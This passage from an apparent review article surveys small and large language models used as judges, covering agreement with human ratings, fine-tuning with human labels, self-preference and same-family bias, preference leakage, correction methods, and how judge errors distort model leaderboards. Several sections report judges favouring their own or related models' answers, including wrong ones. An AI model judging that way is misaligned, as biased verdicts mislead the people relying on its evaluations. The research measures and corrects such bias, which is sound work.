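The abstract gives the lead over the best proprietary model as 0.23, but the paper's results give 0.33. The trained judge's disagreement was 42% of the level expected by chance, compared with 75% for GPT-5 mini.

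The way the researchers split their data probably inflates the lead. Because the dataset was small, they created extra examples by rewording the prompt, changing the order of its parts and hiding some words. They set aside a tenth of the examples for testing only afterward, so variants of the same answer could appear in both training and testing. The judge could then reproduce ratings from its training data instead of evaluating the answer.

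The version trained without the extra examples avoids most of this problem and still beats GPT-5 mini by 0.19. But answers to the same question may have appeared on both sides of the split in that version too. Ai and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping all pairs from one conversation on the same side.

The comparison also covers only OpenAI models, because Wang and Lee lacked access to others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did even worse with examples in the prompt, at 0.047 and 0.010. These figures might be so low because the models used the scale differently from the experts, for instance by giving higher scores throughout, and not because they couldn't tell good answers from bad.

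The same training method also worked on a second task, identifying the emotion in a short text. A 1.7B model trained separately for this task reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the best OpenAI model tested. Because the model was trained separately, this result doesn't show that a judge trained for one task can do the other.

### Small judges without training for the task

Most users don't have hundreds of human ratings for their own task, so they also need to know how well a small judge matches people without such ratings. The largest comparison of judges by size is JudgeProfile, Cao and colleagues' study of 21 open judges. Of its 17 sources, only nine have labels from people, two have labels from AI models, and six are benchmarks such as JudgeBench.

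The table shows accuracy in percent for 10 of the judges. The last column averages seven of the nine human-labelled sources.

| Judge | Parameters | All test pairs | Seven human-labelled sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 59.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7B | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 66.7 | 63.5 |
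| Mistral Small 24B | 24B | 65.2 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7T | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 72.7 | 65.9 |

The average leaves out MT-Bench and a set of summaries, where counting verdicts without a clear winner as errors probably distorts the results. Qwen3.5-4B scored only 33.7% on the summaries, far below chance. Some of that weakness may be real, so leaving the summaries out could make the 4B judge look slightly too good in the last column.

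On these seven sources, Qwen3.5-4B trails Kimi K3 by 4 points, less than half the 9-point gap on all pairs. It does as well as Mistral Small, which has six times as many parameters. Gemma 4 31B does slightly better than the two largest judges, so beyond about 30 billion parameters, size seems to add little to agreement with people. The study includes no OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini models, so it doesn't show how the small judges compare with those.

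Judges with fewer than 4 billion parameters are much weaker, and the two smallest chose the answer in position B about 80% of the time when asked about single qualities. The accuracy figures are based on overall verdicts collected with the answers in only one order, so the table doesn't show how often each judge's verdicts would change if the order were swapped.

Older small models can do much worse at scoring single answers. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The judges' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were too high by an average of 23 and 10 points.

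Neither disagreement among the human raters nor random variation in the judges' scores can explain these results. The average correlation between two raters was 0.97. Each judge scored every answer three times, and Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%. The audit by Norman and colleagues also showed that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

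| Type of question | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both judges matched human ratings best on factual questions and poorly on reasoning and writing. Each row covers only 60 answers, so small differences mean little.

These results are weak evidence against the small reasoning judges of 2026. Neither judge is a reasoning model, and both date from 2024. All the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and half were 77 characters or shorter. Judges may find it hard to rank many poor, short answers even if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Tiwari also didn't test a frontier judge, so we don't know whether a larger model would have matched the raters better.

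### Where large judges depart from human taste

It's tempting to test a small judge by how often it agrees with a large one, but large judges have tastes of their own.

In the advertising study, most judges favored placing the ad at the end of the answer far more strongly than people did. Ai and colleagues turned each judge's choices into scores for the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so a judge with no preference would have a score of 0.25 for each position. With marked ads, the end position scored 0.36 among people and 0.85 with Claude Opus 4.6. With unmarked ads, people preferred the ad late in the answer (0.35) to the end (0.28), but seven of the eight large judges still ranked the end first.

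Part of this gap arises from comparing one judge with a group of people. A model with a slight preference for the end position can choose it nearly every time, while people with different tastes produce more even scores. That doesn't explain why the judges' choices didn't reflect the change in people's favourite position when the "Sponsored" mark disappeared.

The large judges were also inconsistent. When the two versions swapped places, the judges changed their verdicts on 31% of questions on average, and the most consistent judge did so on 24%. These figures include changes between a preference and a tie.

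Large judges can also be much more certain than people about which story is better. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from a non-reasoning model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English or psychology read every pair and chose the story they preferred.

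The automatic judge combined Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B, which are large open models but not the strongest available. For each quality, such as empathy or engagement, the researchers chose the model and prompt that best matched human ratings of older stories. On those stories, the combined judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings.

| Story pairs | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs where the judge chose it |
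|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o, default reasoning | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o, high reasoning | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% is partly because the first is a share of pairs and the second is a share of individual votes. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would choose that model 100% of the time.

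The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of a bias. Readers leaned towards the model without reasoning training, but the judge chose the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs and agreed with their overall preference in only 30% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the readers' preference could be due to chance.

Readers disagreed so much that any single verdict leaves out most of what they thought. Two readers preferred the same story only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and alpha averaged 0.07 across the questions. The researchers argue that readers valued different things, since most readers were individually consistent in which qualities went with their overall choice.

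The judge's scores seem to depend partly on style. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher for engagement, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score. GPT-5 wrote much shorter sentences than GPT-4o, which may have helped it with both the judge and readers. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of nearly equal length, so something else must explain the judge's preference between them.

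*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows that a judge can match human ratings on one set of stories but not on another. It also shows a risk of training a small judge to copy a large one on such a task, since the small judge could learn the large one's bias. The paper didn't include a small judge, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

### What a small judge learns from human labels

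JudgeProfile suggests why a few hundred human labels can help so much. Cao and colleagues separated the differences a judge detects between two answers from the weight it gives each difference. They asked every judge which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, from factual accuracy to warmth, and compared these judgments with the judge's overall choice.

Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of these individual qualities. For example, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. All of them rated the second answer more specific, and every judge with a consistent verdict rated the first more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better. The agreement is partly due to a filter, which kept only the judgments that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Without the filter, agreement falls to about 70%.

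People showed the same pattern in a small test. Seven raters compared 21 pairs chosen for being contentious. They agreed on 93% of the judgments about single qualities, but on only 58% of the overall choices.

If a judge already notices the right things, it may need to learn only which of them a particular group of people values. Cao and colleagues tested this by leaving the judge unchanged and fitting a weight for each quality to the labels from each source:

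$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each $d$ is 1 if answer A has more of the quality, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. Each $w$ is the weight of that quality, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning for Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 63.8% without either method.

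| Training labels | Fitted weights | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 32 per source | 66.0% | not tested |
| 256 per source | 67.8% | 65.7% |
| All 35,156 | 69.5% | 72.9% |

Adjusting the weights works better than fine-tuning when there are few labels, probably because there is less to learn, but fine-tuning works better when there are many. Using the weights takes a lot of computation, because asking about 87 qualities in both orders requires 174 runs of the judge for each pair, although a version with only six qualities still reached 68.6%.

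Fine-tuning on all the labels brought the 4B judge level with Kimi K3, which scored 72.7% without fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from learning to name a winner every time, given the 4B judge's problems with the summaries. Fine-tuning on the same labels also raised the 27B Qwen3.5 model from 70.8% to 75.7%, so training removes a small judge's disadvantage only when the larger judge isn't trained too.

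On SHP, a set of preferences drawn from Reddit, fitted weights also raised the 4B judge from 54.1% to 66.0%, above the 59.6% Kimi K3 scored without them. Kimi K3 reached 68.9% with its own fitted weights.

None of these experiments shows that a small judge trained on one group's preferences matches people in general. The advertising judge was tested on other advertising pairs, the 1.7B judge on other answers about the same website, and the JudgeProfile judges on other pairs from the sources they had trained on. Ai and colleagues say that their result doesn't make an 8B model a stronger general judge than the large ones. Training can even make a judge worse at other tasks, as it did with J4R.

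A judge's preference can make it more accurate on one task and less accurate on another. In JudgeProfile, choosing the wordier answer matched 79% of the AI-generated labels in Nectar, but only 27% of the labels in the correctness part of PPE. A judge that learned from Nectar to favour long answers would often be wrong there. Anyone using a trained judge for a new kind of request therefore needs some new human ratings to test it on, even if it did well on the old kind.

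## Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. On average, the eight judges ranked Claude's answers highest and Qwen's lowest, so these figures don't show that Claude is the more biased judge.

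Researchers need a separate assessment of the same answers to tell whether a judge favours its own because of bias or because they are better. They have used other judges, a reference panel and tasks with known right answers.

### Comparison with other judges

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each of the eight models ranked all eight answers to a question, without seeing who wrote them and in shuffled order. Answer Rank Bias compares the rank an answer gets from its own model with its average rank from the other judges:

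$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, where 1 is the best, and $J$ is the number of judges. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Own-answer win rate | Answer Rank Bias |
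|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the grading criteria from the prompt made little difference. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 places.

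The formula corrects for differences in answer quality, but not in the judges' accuracy. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers about seventh, so a judge that ranked at random would show a bias of about +2.5 towards them. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second, so its bias could hardly exceed 1, and it would get the same score if its answers were the best and it correctly ranked them first.

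The evidence of bias is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked its answers near the middle, where random ranking would produce a bias of only about 0.2. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it's still possible that GPT-5.6 Sol was right about its own and the other judges were wrong.

In three of the four model families, the more capable model had the larger bias, with Gemini as the exception. The smallest judge had 27 billion parameters, and the study didn't compare judges with and without reasoning.

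A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still rank them above where other judges would, because it scores other models' answers even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher.

### Comparison with a reference panel

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each judge with a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its DBG score is the share of pairs on which a judge picks its own answer minus the share on which the panel picks the judge's answer. The panel is an imperfect reference, since it agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs.

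In one test, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters judged their own answers to 500 open-ended requests against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest model picked its own answer 41.7 percentage points more often than a panel did, and the 14B model 2.1 points more often. When the 7B and 72B models judged their own answers against each other's, their biases were 8.4 and 2.0 points, respectively. The researchers conclude that larger judges are less biased.

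Reasoning had no clear effect on how much judges favoured their own answers. Among three 32B models built on Qwen2.5, the ordinary chat model had a bias of 2.6 points, DeepSeek's reasoning version had 4.8, and QwQ, another reasoning model, had 0.6. Differences this small could be due to chance. QwQ also had little room for bias, because the panel already preferred its answers in 92.4% of pairs.

The 0.5B model's large bias may come from random judging rather than self-preference. Suppose the panel prefers a weak model's answers in 5% of pairs. If that model judges at random, it will pick its own answers in 50% of pairs and show a bias of 45 percentage points.

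### Tasks with known right answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, so it did not need a panel. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 97% of the times it picked its own answer, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5 7B and 76% for Llama 3.1 8B.

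Harmful self-preference occurs when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. Larger judges faced this choice less often, but when they did, they were usually more likely to pick their own answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B picked its own wrong answer in 57% of such cases and the 72B model in 86%. The rates for Llama 3.1 were 30% at 8B and 39% at 70B.

Small judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. The table compares the rates for direct verdicts, verdicts after brief reasoning, and verdicts from versions of the judges that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

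| Judge and task | Direct verdict | Brief reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 48.1% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 65.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, facts | 63.6% | 40.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 47.7% | 32.7% | 15.7% |

The improvement was usually smallest on factual questions. The last column involves different models with different answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. And a judge that reasons may pick fewer wrong answers of every kind, in which case the table shows better judging rather than less self-preference.

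### Are small or large judges more biased?

*Beyond the Surface* found more bias in small judges, while *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found more harmful self-preference in large ones. A later experiment suggests that the bias measured in very small judges is mostly error.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated both studies with a control. Whenever a judge's own answer was worse than the competing one, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. They then measured how much more often the judge picked its own:

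$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's worse answer})$$

If a judge can't tell which answer is right, the two probabilities should be about equal. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and only about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

On open-ended requests, the 0.5B Qwen model picked its own answer over a better one 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and picked other models' worse answers just as often. The difference between these two rates grew with model size, from −2.3 percentage points at 3B to 4.9 at 7B and 11.9 at 32B. The next table shows the same pattern for factual questions.

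| Qwen2.5 judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess over control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |

The pattern is weaker in other families and on other tasks. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 had an excess of 0.3 points at 8B and 7.3 at 70B, but on mathematics neither size favoured itself. Some of the largest figures come from few cases, since Qwen2.5 72B gave only 20 wrong answers in the mathematics test. Its wrong answers may also be more convincing than weaker models' wrong answers, which would make it look biased. However, results were similar when the researchers matched models by ability.

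Small judges can therefore look more biased because they make more mistakes, while large judges more often show a preference for their own text that error doesn't explain. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters fall in between, with an excess preference of about −8 to +12 points, depending on the model and task.

The control also weakens the case for using reasoning to reduce the bias. Brief reasoning reduced the remaining bias for some judges but increased it for others, including several Qwen models. Roytburg and colleagues tested reasoning only with ordinary chat models, so their results don't show how a small judge trained to reason would behave.

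### Preference for a model family

A small judge seldom grades its own answers, because people usually use it to compare larger or newer models. It may still favour answers from other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested this in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). They used four open model families, each including one model of 7 to 9 billion parameters and one larger model, and gave no judge its own answers.

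Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Comparing how a Qwen judge treats Qwen and other families would repeat the original mistake, since Qwen's answers may be better. That method suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each family won, with a tie counting as half a win.

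| Family | Judge from the same family | Judges from other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

Random errors could explain the result for Yi, because they pull any win rate towards 50%. They can't explain the other three results, where the judge from the same family gave a win rate further above 50% than the other judges did. Differences in quality don't seem to explain the effect either, since it stayed about the same when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on 248 pairs.

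The medical study also found that judges favoured their own family's answers, ranking them an average of 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, but combining it with the average Answer Rank Bias gives an estimate for the other model in the family. That model ranked the answer about 1.15 places higher than unrelated judges did, a bias almost as large as that of the model that wrote the answer, at about 1.4.

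Small judges of image captions show similar preferences. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested 12 models that can read images, most with 4 to 13 billion parameters. All 12 favoured their own captions, and models in some families, such as LLaVA, favoured one another's. The bias scores measure how far a judge's ratings of its own captions stood out from other judges' ratings, not how many points the judge added.

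Judges don't always favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen 72B favoured its own family 2.8 points less than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. Anyone using a small judge needs to measure this preference on their own task instead of assuming a fixed correction.

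### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model learned from the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained models.

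For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its teacher, $W_{\text{own}}$, with the average win rate $\bar{W}$ from its teacher and the other student's teacher:

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}$$

If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the result is 20%. The leakage score is the average of the results for the two students in a comparison.

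For the Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students gave similar results. Leakage can therefore be large, but it depends on the judges, and here it appeared only in comparisons that included Gemini.

It also weakened as the link between teacher and judge became more distant:

| Link between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
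|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older judge | 2.8% |

Many small judges learned from a larger model and may have picked up its preferences. JudgeLM, for example, trained on GPT-4's scores, so it may favour chatbots that trained on GPT-4's answers. Li and colleagues describe this kind of link but tested the reverse case instead, where the model that wrote the training answers had learned from the judge.

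The training method also matters. When the large models only chose between a student's answers, and the student trained on those choices with DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. A small judge trained on verdicts might likewise inherit less from its teacher than one trained on full explanations, but no experiment here measured that. TIR-Judge-Zero learned from its own attempts instead of copying a teacher, but it could still favour answers from the Qwen family it came from.

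### Why judges favour related text

Judges may favour their own answers partly because they recognise their own writing. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that judges that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

Later results make it less likely that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 study's tests on news summaries with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own worse summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' worse summaries. In the medical study, the judges' average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when they could see who wrote each answer. The judges in the leakage experiment did no better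 than chance at identifying their students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time.

A judge may instead prefer familiar text, meaning text whose next words it can easily predict. Awuni and colleagues found that, on average, judges gave each token in an answer from their own family a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This is consistent with familiarity causing the preference but doesn't prove it, since related models could share both a writing style and standards for a good answer.

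Changing the style of the answers tests more directly whether style causes the bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting all the answers in a humorous style lowered Qwen2.5 7B's bias from 8.4 to 5.9 points. Li and colleagues found that removing stylistic habits lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model from 17.5% to 9.0%. Some bias remained in both tests, so style is probably only part of the cause.

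Shared training data can make models write alike and prefer the same things. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. After this training, the models' biases towards their own answers were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions their developers released. Koyama and colleagues suspect that shared data and reused components explain why some families of image models favour one another.

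### Remedies

Choosing a judge from an unrelated family removes the direct family link, which added 3 to 8 points in tests by Awuni and colleagues. But the unrelated judge may be less accurate. For example, someone comparing Qwen models could replace Qwen3.5-4B with the Llama-based J1-8B, which is much less accurate on JudgeBench. It can also be hard to tell whether a judge is unrelated, because many developers don't disclose what data they used.

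Juries of small judges add little accuracy, but combining judges from several model families lets their preferences offset each other. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise results, compared with a panel that weighted every family equally. Even an equally weighted panel puts a model at a disadvantage if no judge comes from its family. For image captions, Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias with a weighted combination of judges that remained in line with human ratings.

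Statistical correction tries to remove the bias from each judge's results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, start with Elo ratings, which chess players use. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

$$K\,(r - \hat{p})$$

where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the change. UDA has the judge answer the prompt too. A small neural network then measures how closely each competing answer resembles the judge's own, and uses this to adjust $K$ and replace the win or loss with a value in between. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges, so it needs no human labels.

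UDA was trained on 450,000 verdicts from ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and tested on 100 new prompts. Before UDA's correction, judges rated their own models between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. After it, the range was from 15% lower to 4% higher. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Agreement among judges was not enough to produce this improvement. Without information about the judge's own answer, UDA made the judges agree even more, but their correlation with human judgements fell to 0.51. A simple average of the ten judges' ratings did better than UDA, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA is therefore most useful to someone who can run only one judge after training, and even then the judge has to write an answer to every prompt. These correlations are imprecise because the test compared only ten models.

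A small set of human labels may offer a simpler correction. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs that included an answer from a model trained on GPT outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred that answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a prompt designed to reduce bias and 15.6 with brief reasoning. Estimating the bias on separate examples and adjusting the verdicts for it lowered the difference to 7.3 points. None of these studies tried this correction on a small judge. It needs only a sample of examples labelled by people and the judge's verdicts, which are inexpensive to get from a small model.

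## Ranking whole models with an error-prone judge

A judge's bias towards one model does the most damage on a leaderboard, because it affects every comparison involving that model. Errors that favour no particular model largely cancel out in the rankings, so a judge can be poor at picking the better of two answers and still rank models correctly.

### How errors shrink a lead

Suppose two models answer the same prompts, and the stronger one gives the better answer on a share $w$ of them. A judge picks the better answer with probability $q$, whichever model wrote it. The stronger model gets a win when its answer is better and the judge is right, or when its answer is worse and the judge is wrong. Its observed win rate is

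$$wq + (1-w)(1-q) = (1-q) + w(2q-1)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the stronger model's lead:

$$\text{observed lead} = (2q-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $q$ is above one half, the lead shrinks but never changes sign, so enough comparisons will reveal the right order. With $n$ comparisons, the 95% margin of error around an even result is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows how many comparisons make that margin equal to the observed lead when the true win rate is 55%.

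| Judge's accuracy | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | 380 |
| 85% | 53.5% | 780 |
| 81% | 53.1% | 1,000 |
| 65% | 51.5% | 4,270 |

Qwen 3 8B would need about a quarter more comparisons than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the MT-Bench accuracies that Norman and colleagues measured (81% and 85%, respectively). On prompts as hard as those in JudgeBench, where Qwen's accuracy fell to about 65%, it would need more than five times as many as a judge that stayed at 85%.

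These sample sizes are minimums. With them, the expected result lies at the edge of the margin, so a test would detect the lead only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many comparisons. Verdicts from a small judge are cheap, but the evaluator also has to find thousands of suitable prompts and pay for both models' answers.

Larger differences are much easier to detect. If the stronger model gives the better answer 70% of the time, a judge with 65% accuracy will pick it 56% of the time, and about 270 comparisons are enough to detect the difference.

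### When errors favour one model

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever model wrote the better answer. Suppose instead that it is right 63% of the time when the stronger model's answer is better and 67% of the time when the weaker model's is. Its overall accuracy is still about 65%, but the stronger model's observed win rate falls from 51.5% to 49.5%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

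More data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 49.5% more precise. If the judge were 85% accurate, the same two-point bias would lower the stronger model's measured win rate from 53.5% to 51.5%, and it would still rank higher.

A smaller bias can therefore reverse the ranking when the judge is less accurate. If the better model's true win rate is 55%, a bias of 1.5 points against it cancels its measured lead at 65% accuracy, while at 85% accuracy it takes 3.5 points. Awuni and colleagues measured preferences of 3 to 8 points for related models, which would be enough to reverse the order at 65% accuracy.

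### JuStRank

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well 48 judges rank models. Every judge scored answers from 63 models to 500 difficult prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The other 40 came from using ten chat models in four ways each. The researchers combined each judge's scores into a ranking and compared it with one based on about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes, which covered 59 of the models.

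The table shows Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking for some of the judges, each at its best setting.

| Judge | Type | Parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Chat model | 72B | 0.827 |
| URM | Reward model | 8B | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | Not disclosed | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chat model | 405B | 0.812 |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 8B | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat model | 70B | 0.798 |
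| Skywork-Reward | Reward model | 8B | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat model | 8B | 0.778 |
| Eurus-RM | Reward model | 7B | 0.643 |

A correlation of 0.82 means the judge and the human voters put about 91% of model pairs in the same order. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, is 89%, which is close to GPT-4o's. The best 8B reward model matches GPT-4o, but some small judges, such as Eurus-RM, don't rank models well.

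The small chat model's result depends heavily on which of four methods it uses to judge an answer. It could score the answer from 0 to 100, label it from "very bad" to "very good", or compare it with an answer from an early version of GPT-4. In the fourth method, the model was asked whether the answer was good, yes or no, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

| Judge | Score out of 100 | Label | Probability of "yes" | Comparison with GPT-4 |
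|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.704 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.814 | 0.827 | 0.777 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.680 | 0.736 | 0.778 | 0.695 |

GPT-4o did best when it compared answers, while Llama 3.1 8B did best when the researchers read its probabilities. When both compare answers, the gap between them is 0.127, almost three times the gap between their best settings. A user without human votes wouldn't know which setting to choose, so the best-setting figures are somewhat optimistic.

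In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues divide an automatic ranking into four parts: the prompts, the judge, the type of verdict and the method of combining verdicts. In JuStRank, the judge and the type of verdict had strong effects, but the method of combining verdicts had no significant effect.

If the judge compares every model with the same reference model, the choice of reference can also affect how closely the ranking matches the human one. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), the correlation with the human ranking was 0.457 with GPT-4.1 as the reference and 0.543 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

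Many judges in JuStRank gave win rates further from 50% than people did, although random errors should pull win rates towards 50%. Where people preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues suggest that disagreement among voters makes the human win rates less extreme, and that judges may also rely on simple cues to recognise strong models. Llama 3.1 8B gave less extreme win rates than people did in three of its four settings, so separating two models with it would take more prompts.

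The judges that ranked models well tended to have smaller biases towards particular models. With the yes-or-no method, Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest biases of all 48 judges. This may explain its accurate rankings, although win rates close to 50% also limit how large the biases can be. Most judges shared some biases. For example, people ranked one version of GPT-4 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Averaging the judges' rankings wouldn't correct a shared error like this.

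JuStRank has two main limitations as evidence about small reasoning judges. The chat models it used as judges date from 2023 and 2024 and gave verdicts without reasoning. The judges and the voters also saw different prompts, because Chatbot Arena hadn't released the text behind the votes, so some of their disagreement may come from that difference.

### Later tests

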